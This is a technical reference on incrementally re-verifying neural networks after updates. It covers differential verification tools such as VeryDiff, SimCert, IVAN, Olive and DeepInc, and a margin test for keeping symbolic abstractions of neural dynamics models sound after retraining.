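Unlike retraining, pruning alone leaves many weights unchanged. The paper's longer preprint, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), includes a more relevant test, which compares digit networks with versions that had 21% or 51% of their weights removed and were then trained further to recover their accuracy. VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 484 of 3,200 queries when it tracked the difference between the networks, and in 106 when it subtracted separate zonotopes. Tracking the difference still helped after retraining, but about three quarters of the queries remained undecided, even counting those where VeryDiff found a counterexample as decided.

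On the aircraft networks, VeryDiff proved 150 queries when it tracked the difference and 149 when it didn't, and tracking made the typical query slightly slower. These networks have five inputs, about as many as a small dynamics model, and splitting a region is much more effective in five dimensions than in the digit networks' 784. Cells are also small, so many neurons may be on throughout a cell or off throughout it. If every neuron in both networks is like this, subtracting the two networks' formulas in the same x already gives the exact difference. The large gains on digits may therefore not carry over to small dynamics models. But an abstraction with hundreds of thousands of cells leaves time for only a few splits per cell, and these benchmarks don't measure that case.

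Tracking the difference between two networks helps less when their weights differ more. In a test on networks that classify rice varieties, *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports median speedups above 100 when the absolute weight differences add up to less than 20, and much smaller gains for larger differences. For networks that were only pruned, tracking the difference raised the number of proofs from 200 to 236. For networks that were pruned and then trained for five more rounds, the increase was only from 339 to 347. The gains were also smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two, probably because errors build up from layer to layer.

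Tracking the difference slowed VeryDiff down and slightly reduced the number of proofs when the task was to show that two classifiers always choose the same label. A bound on the change in scores rarely proves this, because even a small change can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Drift does not have this problem, because a dynamics model outputs numbers and the abstraction needs a bound on how much those numbers change.

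Deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. VeryDiff splits only the input region and is not guaranteed to reach an answer. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the preprint notes that current equivalence verifiers have no principled argument covering rounding errors when the network runs. After a very small update, these errors could be comparable to the drift itself, so a careful user would add an allowance for them.

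### Extensions from 2026, and guarantees for most inputs

The methods so far give both networks the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts the zonotope method to a single network that receives two slightly different inputs. The two inputs share one large unknown and each has a small one of its own, because completely separate unknowns would lose the fact that the inputs are close. If an input runs from 0 to 1 and the two copies may differ by up to 0.1, the shared unknown covers ±0.45 around the centre and each separate one covers ±0.05. The paper proves that this represents exactly the allowed pairs.

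Earlier methods for this problem handled 15 ReLU neurons, while the paper's method handles networks with 500 neurons, or with six layers of 50. The paper applies the method to one network at a time, not to a network before and after an update, but the same idea could help compare trajectories of an old and a new model, whose states already differ after the first step.

SimCert, a tool by Li and colleagues, gives a weaker guarantee because a tiny set of inputs can make a worst-case bound fail. It certifies that the two networks differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region, for example 99.99% of its volume. It first tracks the difference as above, which gives two linear functions of the input that bound the difference from below and above across the region. It then treats the input as random and uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance, to limit how often those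 functions can exceed ε.

The SimCert experiments compared an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons to pruned versions of itself. With a 99.99% probabilistic guarantee, SimCert certified regions with a radius 9% to 20% larger than the worst-case method did. This is a modest gain for giving up a guarantee that covers every input. SimCert's treatment of pruning assumes that the surviving weights stay the same, so these results do not show how it performs after retraining.

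This kind of certificate cannot guarantee that an abstraction is sound, because it puts no limit on what happens in the remaining 0.01% of the cell. Trajectories may also reach these exceptional states far more often than their volume suggests. For example, if every neuron in one layer is off throughout a cell, the model sends the whole cell to a single point. If that point is an exceptional state in the next cell, every trajectory through the first cell will reach it.

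Even under the favourable assumption that the state is spread evenly over its cell at every step, the chance of meeting at least one exception in 10,000 steps is about 63%. An interval Markov decision process does not solve this problem, because its probabilities describe the noise and must hold for every state in the cell, whereas SimCert's probability describes which state in the cell occurs.

However, the first half of SimCert's calculation is still useful for a sound abstraction. In one of the paper's examples, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. The difference is therefore always between −0.54 and 0.43, which gives a drift bound of 0.54 for every input, only slightly larger than the limit ε = 0.5. The second half applies Bernstein's inequality, which guarantees only that at least 23.6% of inputs stay within ε. The inequality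 is very loose here, since a direct calculation from the same two lines gives 77.8%.

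## How many cells keep their transitions after a small update?

In a four-dimensional model, roughly nine in ten cells should keep their successor lists if the output drift is 1% of the cell width, and fewer than half should if it is 10%. These figures come from a rough estimate, derived below, of how many cells have a drift smaller than their margin. A cell that passes this test has an old successor list that is still sound. Once the drift bound is known, the test takes one comparison per cell and input and no new query to the network.

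### The margin test

Let E be the stored reach enclosure of cell q under input u. Its margin μ is the distance from E to the nearest cell that is not a recorded successor, with everything outside the grid counted as one more cell. Let δ be an upper bound on the output drift over q. We measure both distances by the largest difference in any coordinate. The test is

if δ < μ, every output of the new model from q under u lies in a recorded successor.

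To prove it, take any state x in q. The old output f(x, u) lies in E, and the new output is at most δ away from it. If the new output lay in a cell r that is not a recorded successor, r would contain a point within δ of E. But every such cell is at least μ away from E, and μ is larger than δ. So the new output lies in a recorded successor. (The proof follows directly from the definitions and is not a published theorem about abstractions.)

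Margins take very little computation. On a grid of boxes, the cells that a box-shaped enclosure touches form a solid block, and the margin is the smallest gap between a face of the enclosure and the matching face of the block. Computing it takes 2n subtractions in n dimensions. For the cart and pole, storing one margin for each of the 384,000 pairs of cell and input takes about 1.5 megabytes.

If branch and bound has removed an arrow, the program should keep the tighter range it proved and compute the margin from that. In the toy network from the first section, bound propagation enclosed the outputs of M in [1.2, 2.2], which overlaps the unsafe cell H. Branch and bound then proved that the outputs stay at or below 1.7, and the range [1.2, 1.7] gives a margin of 0.2. With the looser enclosure, the margin would be zero and M would fail the test after any update.

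If the graph has to cover the real system through the new model, the margin must also allow for the new model's error bound ε, so the test becomes δ + ε < μ.

The closest published result is for classifiers. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prepare verification queries for Ising machines, which are special hardware for searching over yes-or-no choices. A pruned network needs fewer choices, so they verify the pruned network and transfer the result to the original. They prove that if no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) differs by at most 2τ. If the pruned network's margin is above 2τ throughout a region, the original therefore classifies the whole region correctly.

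The factor of 2 arises because two scores can move towards each other. In an abstraction, the output moves but the grid lines stay fixed, so the margin needs to be only δ. Li and colleagues' formula for τ is the norm recursion from the previous section written as a sum, and it can be just as loose. The paper's main experiments test its encodings and solvers, not how often this transfer succeeds.

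The theorem also works in the other direction: if the pruned network's worst margin is −2τ or lower, the original network is not robust. Similarly, in an abstraction, if the old model sends some state to a point inside a successor cell and more than δ from its boundary, the new model also sends that state into the cell, so the transition remains valid. Storing one such state per transition is enough to check this.

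### From the test to an update procedure

The test leads to a simple procedure for each cell and input:

1. Bound the drift, with any of the methods from the previous section.
2. If the drift is below the margin, keep the successor list.
3. Otherwise flag the cell and enlarge its enclosure by the drift, using a separate bound for each coordinate and each direction. If the enlarged enclosure touches no new cell, keep the list.
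4. If it does touch a new cell, compute a fresh enclosure from the new weights and replace the list.

Step 3 helps only if the drift bounds differ between coordinates or directions, because when a single number bounds the drift, a flagged cell always reaches a new cell as its enclosure grows.

In the earlier four-cell example, b is a constant added to every output, so the drift is simply the change in b.

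| Cell | Range at b = 0.22 | Old successors | Margin | Drift 0.025 (b = 0.245) | Drift 0.04 (b = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | [0.22, 0.345] | q₁, q₂ | 0.155 | passes | passes |
| q₂ | [0.345, 0.47] | q₂ | 0.03 | passes | flagged, gains q₃ |
| q₃ | [0.47, 0.52] | q₂, q₃ | 0.22 | passes | passes |
| q₄ | [0.52, 0.57] | q₃ | 0.02 | flagged, no change | flagged, no change |

The smaller update flags only q₄, whose transitions have not changed. The margin of q₄ is small because its range begins just above q₂, but the update moves the range upwards, away from q₂. If the program is given only the drift bound of 0.025, it enlarges the range to [0.495, 0.595], which touches q₂, and has to compute a new enclosure. If it is also given that no output falls, it gets [0.52, 0.595] in step 3 and keeps the list. The larger update flags q₂ and q₄, but only the transitions of q₂ have changed.

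The test can raise false alarms even when the direction of the drift is known. In the toy network, changing −1.5 to −1.7 left the graph correct, and changing it to −1.9 sent part of M into H. The test flags M in both cases because the drifts on M, 0.4 and 0.8, are above the margin of 0.2. For the harmless update, adding the largest upward drift, 0.4, to the largest old output, 1.7, gives an upper bound of 2.1. But the old output reaches 1.7 at x = 1.5, where the drift is zero, so no state has both values, and the new model's outputs never exceed 1.9. Computing a fresh enclosure, or splitting the cell before bounding the drift, can rule out such false alarms.

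A program can also avoid step 4 by adding the doubtful arrow. The graph stays sound but becomes a little less precise. This loss of precision can be worthwhile because extra arrows increase margins. If q₄ has an arrow to q₂ from the start, its margin rises from 0.02 to 0.18 and it passes both updates. The arrow does no harm to the specification "stay below 0.5", because q₄ already lies above 0.5. An engineer who expects frequent retraining could add such arrows in advance wherever they don't shrink the winning set.

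We can also treat the new model as the old one plus a disturbance no larger than the drift, which connects the problem to work on controllers for systems with disturbances. In *Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment*, Bai, Mallik and colleagues (2019) criticise existing methods because any change in the disturbance model means recomputing the entire abstraction and controller. Sağlam and colleagues (2025) make much the same complaint about abstractions that have to be rebuilt whenever knowledge of the dynamics changes. A method that updates an abstraction when a disturbance bound grows could in principle also handle retraining, given a bound on the drift.

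### A rough estimate of how many cells pass

Suppose every cell has width h in each of n dimensions, and the drift is at most e in every coordinate, with e smaller than h. A box-shaped enclosure has 2n faces. The gap between a face and the next grid line outside it lies somewhere between 0 and h. If every value is equally likely, the gap is larger than e with probability 1 − e/h. If the gaps of different faces are also independent, the share of cells that pass is about

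(1 − e/h)²ⁿ.

This is a back-of-the-envelope derivation, not a published result, and nobody should rely on it without checking it against real margins. It gives:

| Drift as a share of cell width | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 28% | 19% |

For the one-dimensional four-cell example with h = 0.25, the formula predicts that 3.2 cells pass the smaller update and 2.8 the larger. The actual numbers are 3 and 2, but four cells are far too few to test the formula.

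If the cart-and-pole abstraction followed the estimate, a 1% drift would flag about 30,000 of its 384,000 cell-input pairs, and a 10% drift would flag about 219,000.

Finer grids have a larger share of flagged cells after an update. For small drifts, this share is about 2n·e/h, where n is the number of dimensions, e is the drift and h is the cell width, so halving the cell width doubles it. In four dimensions, halving the width also multiplies the total number of cells by 16, so the number of flagged cells grows about 32-fold. Refining the grid to get better guarantees therefore adds work at every update.

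The number of cells that pass depends heavily on how tight the drift bound is. In the previous section's three-layer example, the bound from norms was 0.12 and the cells were 0.1 wide. A bound larger than the cell width flags every cell, regardless of the true drift. For 92% of cells to pass in four dimensions, the bound would have to be 0.001, or 120 times tighter.

Knowing the direction of the drift helps too. If all outputs move the same way in each coordinate, only n of the 2n faces move outwards, so the exponent drops from 2n to n. For a drift of 10% in four dimensions, this raises the share of cells that keep their transitions from 43% to 66%.

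### Where the estimate goes wrong

The assumption that faces fall evenly relative to the grid is the most likely to fail, because many dynamics models predict over a short time step, in which the state barely moves. For example, if cells have width 0.1 and a state variable rises by 0.001 per step, the cell from 0.3 to 0.4 maps to [0.301, 0.401]. Every other cell's lower face also lands 0.001 above a grid line. With a drift bound of 0.002 in either direction, every cell fails, although the formula predicts that 96% pass.

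Position variables often behave like this. The next position is the old position plus speed times the time step, so at low speeds the enclosure almost coincides with the cell. The problem is worst near an equilibrium, where the state barely changes, and a controller may well operate there most of the time.

Independence can also fail. If one layer's neurons are all off throughout a region, the model sends every cell in that region to the same point. These cells have identical enclosures and margins, so if the drift on them is the same, they all pass or all fail. The formula could still be about right on average but badly wrong for any one update.

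The drift also differs between cells. Retraining on data from one part of the state space may change the predictions there much more than elsewhere, which a single value of e does not capture. A better estimate uses each cell's own drift in each coordinate and averages the resulting probabilities. If splitting has produced cells of different sizes, the relevant width is that of the cells where the outputs land.

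The formula is useful mainly for choosing a grid, before any margins have been computed. Once an abstraction exists, the program can sort the stored margins and count how many exceed a given drift. Doing this before retraining would show how large an update the abstraction can tolerate. Both methods count only the cells that pass the test, so the number whose successor lists are still sound may be higher.

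### Models with noise

Adams and colleagues store a range of probabilities for each pair of cells. In their stretched coordinates, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of landing in a cell with sides [aⱼ, bⱼ] when the network predicts the point z is

g(z) = the product over j of Φ(bⱼ − zⱼ) − Φ(aⱼ − zⱼ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The stored range runs from the smallest to the largest value of g over the enclosure of the cell's outputs.

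After an update, the new outputs lie in the old enclosure enlarged by the drift. The smallest and largest values of g over this larger set give a valid range for the new model without another pass through the network. This range is never narrower than the old one. Each factor in the product changes by at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, per unit change in zⱼ, so a drift of δ in every coordinate moves each end of the range by at most about 0.4·n·δ. For four dimensions and a drift of 1% of the noise's standard deviation, this bound is 0.016.

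If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the four-cell example, the probability of moving from q₂ to q₃ at b = 0.22 is between 0.06 and 0.38, depending on where in q₂ the state is. Allowing for a drift of 0.025 in either direction widens this range to between 0.04 and 0.47. The true range at b = 0.245 is 0.10 to 0.47, so the upper bound had to rise, but the lower bound fell only because the calculation ignored the direction of the drift.

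The margin test has no real equivalent for transition probabilities. An arrow stays correct until an output crosses a grid line, but almost any drift changes the probabilities a little, so a tight range needs widening after almost every update. This usually lowers the guaranteed probability only somewhat, whereas without probabilities, a drift slightly larger than the margin can add an arrow into an unsafe cell and empty the winning set.

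Skipping the formula and moving both ends of every range by 0.4·n·δ gives valid ranges, but they can be too wide to be useful. A distant unsafe cell whose true probability is practically zero would get an upper bound of 0.016. The upper bounds of 63 such cells would add up to at least 1, so the worst-case calculation could assign much of the probability to them. Evaluating g again avoids this, because g is almost flat far from the target cell. This takes two evaluations for every pair of cells, and an abstraction with 15,000 cells has 225 million pairs per input.

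### Many updates in a row

An online learner may update its weights thousands of times. A cell that passes the check after an update keeps its old enclosure, which is valid only for the weights used to compute it, so the program has to record which weights each stored enclosure came from.

The simplest method is to subtract each update's drift from the cell's margin and flag the cell when no margin is left. This is sound by the triangle inequality, but it can flag cells unnecessarily when updates cancel. Suppose b goes from 0.22 to 0.24 and back to 0.22. The drifts add up to 0.04, which exceeds q₂'s margin of 0.03, so q₂ is flagged even though the model is the same as it was at the start.

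A better method stores a version number with each cell and measures the drift directly from that version's weights to the current weights. In the example, the drift is 0.02 after the first update and 0 after the second, so q₂ passes both times. When the program recomputes a cell, it gives the cell the current version number. It must also keep the old weights, but these are small compared with the abstraction. The cart-and-pole network has about 68,000 weights, or 270 kilobytes, so a hundred versions take 27 megabytes. The program can delete a version once no cell refers to it.

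Obsolete arrows also accumulate. When b moves to 0.26, the arrows from q₁ to itself and from q₃ to q₂ stay in the graph because both cells pass the test. The program can't delete them without computing a new enclosure if it has only the size of the drift. If it is given that every output has risen by exactly 0.04, it can shift the old ranges to [0.26, 0.385] and [0.51, 0.56] and delete both arrows.

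So at some point a full rebuild is worthwhile. One way to decide when is to periodically recompute a few hundred randomly chosen cells and compare their new successor lists with the stored ones. If the stored lists are much longer on average than the new ones, the graph has lost precision. A random sample is enough because obsolete arrows affect only precision, and the margin test has already ensured soundness for every cell.

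Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020) use similar bookkeeping in what they call lazy abstraction. The variance of their Gaussian process model at a state measures how uncertain the estimate is there. For each discrete state, the program stores the round of data collection in which it last computed the transitions. After each new round, it adds up how much the variance has fallen since the stored round, over all state dimensions. If the total exceeds a threshold ρ, it recomputes the transitions from that state for all inputs and stores the new round number. Otherwise it copies the old transitions.

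The test case is a car with adaptive cruise control that follows another car. The air drag on both cars is unknown. The state consists of the two speeds and the distance between the cars. Each round adds 80 data points, and with ρ = 0.2 the procedure stops after six rounds, when the winning set no longer grows. The final abstraction has 35,017 states, 11 inputs and 296,727 transitions.

Hashimoto and colleagues report that their approach took significantly less time than recomputing everything in each round, but it produced a smaller winning set. They plot the times but don't give the numbers. Their approach also used a second shortcut to compute the winning set faster, so the comparison doesn't show how much time lazy abstraction saves by itself. Their formula for the amount of computation counts the transitions that the program recomputes or copies, but it leaves out the check, which needs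 the new variance at every state. The margin test also involves computation that is easy to overlook, because it needs a drift bound for every cell.

The resemblance does not extend to the guarantee. The error bounds of Hashimoto and colleagues can only shrink, so a skipped state has at worst some unnecessary transitions, and their abstraction stays sound for any positive threshold ρ. The choice of ρ trades computing time against precision.

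Retraining can move a network's outputs in any direction, including into cells that the old model never reached. Skipping a cell is therefore safe only if its outputs provably stay inside the old successors, and the cell's margin limits how much drift this allows. Suppose an engineer borrowed the lazy rule and recomputed only the cells whose drift exceeds 0.05. After the update to b = 0.26, the drift is 0.04 everywhere, so all four cells would be skipped. The graph would still have no arrow from q₂ to q₃, and its proof that the state stays below 0.5 would be false.

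## Can the branch-and-bound proof of an old query be replayed on the new weights?

The proof can be replayed on the new weights if the verifier recomputes the bounds. The splits in a specification tree still cover every input after an update, so the verifier can start from the old cases instead of searching for them again.

Replay is useful for cells that fail the margin test and where bound propagation is so loose that only branch and bound can remove an arrow. Each such proof may need hundreds of bounding calls, each of which computes bounds for one case. Many other cells that fail the margin test don't need replay, because bound propagation on the new weights quickly gives a fresh enclosure that rules out any new arrow.

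### Why the splits carry over

In the toy network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + 0.2, the query was whether every output from the cell M = [1, 2] stays below 2, where the unsafe cell H begins. The proof split into two cases, with the second neuron either off or on. The table shows what happens to these cases when retraining changes that neuron's bias, −1.5.

| Number in the second neuron | Neuron off | Neuron on | Result |
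|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (old) | x ≤ 1.5, outputs 1.2 to 1.7 | x ≥ 1.5, outputs 1.2 to 1.7 | proved |
| −1.7 | x ≤ 1.7, outputs 1.2 to 1.9 | x ≥ 1.7, outputs 1.6 to 1.9 | proved |
| −1.9 | x ≤ 1.9, outputs 1.2 to 2.1 | x ≥ 1.9, outputs 2.0 to 2.1 | false |

The margin test flagged M after both updates. Replaying the proof takes two bounding calls and shows that only the second update is harmful. The boundary between the cases moves from 1.5 to 1.7 or 1.9, but the two cases together still cover all of M.

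Ugare and colleagues prove that verifying every leaf of a specification tree on the new weights proves the query on those weights, whatever the tree's size. The proof is by induction. A tree with a single node is just the query itself, and splitting a leaf replaces one case with two that together cover it, so the leaves of any tree cover the whole query. The tree can come from any network with the same architecture, though a badly chosen one can slow verification without making the proof wrong.

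If the new bound at a leaf is too loose, the verifier splits that leaf further, as in any branch-and-bound proof. No path can split the same neuron twice, so the process always ends. If a leaf contains a real counterexample, the query is false and the program adds the missing arrow to the graph.

A verifier can also split the input region by cutting a box in half along one dimension. These splits are defined only by input coordinates, so the cases stay the same after an update. Splitting the input works with any activation function, whereas splitting neurons gives a complete proof only for piecewise linear ones such as ReLU. Input splitting suits a small dynamics model, which has few inputs to split and may well use a smooth activation such as tanh.

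The trees take up little memory. A tree with 100 leaves has 99 splits, or about 400 bytes at four bytes per split. If a tenth of the 384,000 cell-input pairs in the cart-and-pole abstraction needed a tree this size, the trees would take up about 15 megabytes in total.

If the new network needs the same tree as the old one, replaying the proof saves just under half of the bounding calls. A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. A proof from scratch computes a bound at every node, because the verifier has to try each case before splitting it. Replay computes bounds only at the L leaves, so larger savings require a smaller tree.

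### How IVAN shortens the old tree

IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, uses the old proof to find out which splits were worth making. Verifiers choose each split with a scoring rule that tries to predict how much it will help, and the prediction is often wrong. After the proof, the actual effect is known. IVAN measures it as

improvement = min(bound of first child, bound of second child) − bound of parent,

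where a higher bound is closer to a proof. A split that greatly improves one case and barely helps the other gets a low value, because the verifier still has to settle the worse case.

IVAN uses these values in two ways. First, it reorders future splits. For each neuron, it averages the improvement over all the places where the old proof split on that neuron, and then combines the average with the usual score:

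new score = α · (usual score) + (1 − α) · (average improvement − θ).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the usual score, and a split counts as weak if its improvement is below θ.

Second, IVAN prunes weak splits from the old tree. Removing a split merges its two cases. Each case had its own subtree of further splits, but the merged case can keep only one. IVAN keeps the subtree of the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, on the assumption that its splits will suit the merged case better, and deletes the other. The result is still a specification tree, so its leaves cover the whole query.

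The paper illustrates this with a network that has two inputs and four ReLUs. The query is whether the output plus 14 is never negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. On the original network, the first lower bound is −7, which is too low to prove this, and the verifier makes four splits before it succeeds. On the updated network, the verifier produces the same tree of splits when it starts from scratch.

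| Method on the updated network | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| Start from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Reuse the old tree | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch with reordered splits | 5 | 2 |
| Reuse the pruned tree | 3 | 0 |

The first split in the old proof was weak. Removing it also removes one of the two subtrees below it, which leaves a tree with three leaves, and the new bounds prove all three.

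Ugare and colleagues also tried a more obvious form of reuse. They expressed verification queries as optimisation problems and started the commercial solver GUROBI from an earlier solution. This warm start brought no significant speedup in their experiments.

### A guarantee when only the last layer changes

Ugare and colleagues prove a bound on how far the weights can move before an old tree might stop working. Their Theorem 4 covers changes to the last layer's weight matrix only. It uses three quantities from the old proof:

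- s, the lowest bound over all the leaves, which is positive if the tree proved the query
- η, the greatest length that the vector of last-hidden-layer activations can have, according to the computed bounds
- C, the vector of coefficients with which the outputs enter the query.

Let ΔW be the change in the last weight matrix, and measure it by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If

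‖ΔW‖ ≤ |s| / (‖C‖ · η),

then the old tree proves the query on the new network exactly when it proved it on the old one.

In the toy network, the highest output on M is 1.7 and the limit is 2, so s = 0.3. The query involves a single output with coefficient −1, so ‖C‖ = 1. The vector of hidden activations, (x, ReLU(x − 1.5)), is longest at x = 2, where its length is about 2.06. The theorem therefore allows a change of up to 0.3/2.06, or about 0.145. It covers changing the output weight from −2 to −1.9, a change of 0.1. Changing the weight to −1.8, a change of 0.2, is too large for the theorem, but replaying the proof still succeeds because the output still never exceeds 1.7.

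The condition is a form of the margin test, because ‖ΔW‖ · η is the norm bound on output drift from earlier in this reference and s/‖C‖ is the distance between the proved bound and the limit. If the condition holds and the old tree proved the query, the query is also true for the new network and no replay is needed. Ugare and colleagues instead use the theorem to identify updates for which replay without pruning reaches its best possible speedup. In an abstraction, most queries that meet the condition would belong to cells that pass the margin test anyway. Replay is needed for larger updates, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the old tree will be enough for them.

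The theorem also doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, which retraining usually makes. Ugare and colleagues leave a bound for the full method to future work because it would require modeling how arbitrary weight changes affect the output and how reuse interacts with reordering. Their experiments do change weights throughout the network.

### Speedups on quantized networks

The main experiments use five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 neurons. Ugare and colleagues quantized each one, rounding its weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and checked whether small changes to the pixels could change the predicted class. The table gives the ordinary verifier's total time divided by IVAN's on the same queries.

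| Classifier | 16-bit, reuse only | 16-bit, full IVAN | 8-bit, reuse only | 8-bit, full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| Objects, convolutional | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| Objects, wide | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Objects, deep | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16 bits, and the full method gains less from the old proof on every network. Reusing the tree without pruning it gains little at 8 bits, and on one network it was slower than starting again. (The value of 2.51 is above the theoretical limit of 2 for plain reuse. That limit assumes that every bounding call takes the same time, that choosing splits takes none, and that a fresh proof would produce the same tree.)

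Most of the benefit comes from a few hard queries. For the fully connected classifier at 16 bits, 86 queries had old trees with at most five nodes, and IVAN reduced their total time only from 19.1 to 18.1 seconds. Another 12 queries had larger trees, and IVAN reduced their total time from 160.4 to 22.8 seconds. One of these 12 went from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a speedup of 43, because pruning cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28 and left only 14 leaves to bound. Without that query, the speedup for this classifier would fall from about 4.4 to about 2.7.

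The cells of an abstraction are small, so bound propagation may settle most of their queries with few splits or none. On a fine grid, replay could therefore save very little in total, even if it works well on the hard cells.

The experiment closest to a small dynamics model uses the ACAS-XU networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The verifier splits the input region instead of neurons, much as one would split a cell. IVAN was 9.5 times faster at 16 bits and 3.1 times faster at 8 bits. These are also ratios of total time, so hard queries dominate them. The geometric mean of the speedups, which weights easy and hard queries equally, was 3.8.

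The speedups are larger than for the image classifiers, probably because the trees are larger. At 16 bits, proofs from scratch produced trees with 285 nodes on average. The ACAS-XU queries cover large parts of the input space, whereas a cell covers a small part, so cell queries should have smaller trees and smaller speedups. But an engineer who uses a coarse grid to limit the number of cells would have harder queries, more like the ACAS-XU ones.

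### Larger changes and fine-tuning

To find out where reuse stops helping, Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. They ran 100 queries for each network and size of change.

| Classifier | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
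| Objects, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 2%, IVAN was faster than a fresh start on all five networks. At 5%, it took nearly twice as long on one network and was barely faster on three others. At 10%, it was slower on four.

Reuse can be slower because the verifier starts at the leaves. If the old tree has 100 leaves and the new network would need only ten, replay still makes at least 100 bounding calls, while a fresh proof with good splits would make 19. Two simple precautions, neither from the paper, can help. The program can try to bound the whole cell before it opens the tree. This adds no computation in an abstraction, because the fresh enclosure of a flagged cell is exactly this bound. The program can also work down the old tree from the top and stop wherever a bound is good enough. If the old tree has L leaves and its splits suffice, this takes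 at most 2L − 1 calls, but it loses most of the saving from replay when the whole tree is needed.

None of these experiments used gradient-based fine-tuning, the usual way to update a dynamics model. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% random change alters a network more than quantization, pruning or fine-tuning does in practice, since those often affect some layers much more than others. This may be true of light fine-tuning, but the experiments don't test it. Random changes to many weights tend to cancel out in a neuron's input, whereas gradient steps push the weights in coordinated directions to change the output. A fine-tuning update could therefore move the outputs further than random noise of the same size. It is worth timing tree reuse on a few of your own updates before relying on it.

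Such a trial could also be used to set α and θ. An engineer who retrains every week, for example, could tune them on last week's update. Ugare and colleagues tuned both with an automatic search. When they set θ to 0 on the fully connected classifier, reordering alone brought no speedup, because weak splits were then not penalized. The full method was less sensitive to θ and still ran about 2.5 times faster than the baseline.

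### Trying the most suspicious cases first

IVAN determines which cases to check but not their order. The order matters only if the query is false, because the verifier can then stop at the first counterexample, and a good order can save most of the work. If the query is true, the verifier has to prove every leaf anyway. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that uses the old tree to choose the order.

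Olive ranks the nodes of the old tree by the bound that the old proof computed at each node and by the node's depth. A node that only just passed on the old weights is more likely to fail on the new ones. A deep node has many neurons fixed as on or off, so its bound is less distorted by approximation, and a poor bound is more likely to indicate a real counterexample.

The method has two versions. The greedy version always checks the most suspicious case next. The balanced version also checks some cases that look safe, because the ranking may be misleading if the new network differs too much from the old one.

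*Network and specficiation*, a web page with a small worked example for Olive, compares the methods on a query that the updated network violates. Starting from scratch takes six bounding calls, and IVAN takes three. The greedy version of Olive starts with the leaf that had the lowest old bound and finds the counterexample in one call.

In the main evaluation, Zhang and colleagues altered five image classifiers by pruning and quantization, which gave 15 new networks and 1,445 queries. They chose image regions for which the old trees had many nodes, because a tree with one node contains nothing to reuse. This makes the queries harder than a random sample. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on queries with counterexamples and about as fast on queries that were true.

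In an abstraction, a counterexample means that the model has gained a transition. After a small update, most non-transitions should still hold, so Olive would do no better than IVAN on most cells. It would help with the cells that have changed, and finding those early is valuable if a single new transition can empty the winning set. A program could apply the same idea across cells by starting with the flagged cells whose old bounds were closest to failing, so that it finds serious problems before checking the rest.

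Cases can also be ranked without an old proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) orders them by their potential to contain counterexamples while verifying a single network from scratch. An incremental verification tool should therefore beat the best available from-scratch verifier, and those verifiers keep improving.

### Checking whether the old contradictions still hold

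Some verifiers combine the network's equations with the condition that the query is violated, then search for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If none exist, the query is true. Reluplex, one such verifier, splits neurons into on and off cases and closes a case when one of its equations cannot hold within the known ranges of its variables.

In the toy network, a violation means that the output y is at least 2. When the second neuron is off, y = x + 0.2 and x is at most 1.5, so y is at most 1.7 and no violation is possible.

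Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reuse these contradictions in a solver called DeepInc. For each closed case, DeepInc stores the splits that led to it, which equation gave the contradiction, and which variables the solver had on the left-hand sides of its equations at the time. After an update, it proceeds as follows:

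1. Make the same splits in the new network.
2. Rearrange the new equations so that the same variables are on the left.
3. Tighten the ranges of the variables in the stored equation, using linear programming.
4. Check whether the equation is still impossible. If it is, the case is closed again.

When −1.5 becomes −1.7, the stored equation is still y = x + 0.2, but the off case now includes x up to 1.7. The right-hand side is then at most 1.9, so the contradiction still holds. If −1.5 instead becomes −1.9, the right-hand side can reach 2.1 and the contradiction no longer holds.

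DeepInc therefore stores a little more than IVAN. IVAN's specification tree records which cases to check, and DeepInc also records which equation to check in each case. It needs the equation because the same equations can be rearranged in many ways, and finding a rearrangement that exposes the contradiction is a large part of Reluplex's work. If the old network violated the query, DeepInc instead searches for a new counterexample in the case that contained the old one and in nearby cases.

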